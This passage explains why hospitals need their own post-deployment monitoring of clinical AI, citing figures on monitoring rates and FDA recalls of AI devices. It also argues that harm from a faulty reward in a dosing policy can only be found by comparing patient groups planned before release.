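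*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that only 58.1% of US hospitals that used machine learning in 2024 evaluated and monitored it after introducing it. Manufacturers seem to plan for monitoring less often than hospitals do it. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study in which only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models included plans for surveillance after release.

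Public safety reports are not a reliable substitute for a hospital's own monitoring. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 AI devices authorised in the United States up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within about 15 months of authorisation. For 22 of the 43, they found no report in either the FDA's database of adverse events or a collection of safety notices from 18 European countries. Some reports may exist under other product names, but a hospital that waited for public warnings would probably have missed many of these problems.

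A faulty reward would be especially hard to find in such databases. A nurse can report a frozen screen or an impossible dose, but a policy that gives slightly too little vasopressor to many patients causes deaths that look like ordinary deaths from sepsis. The hospital can detect this harm only by comparing groups of patients, so it has to arrange the comparison before release.
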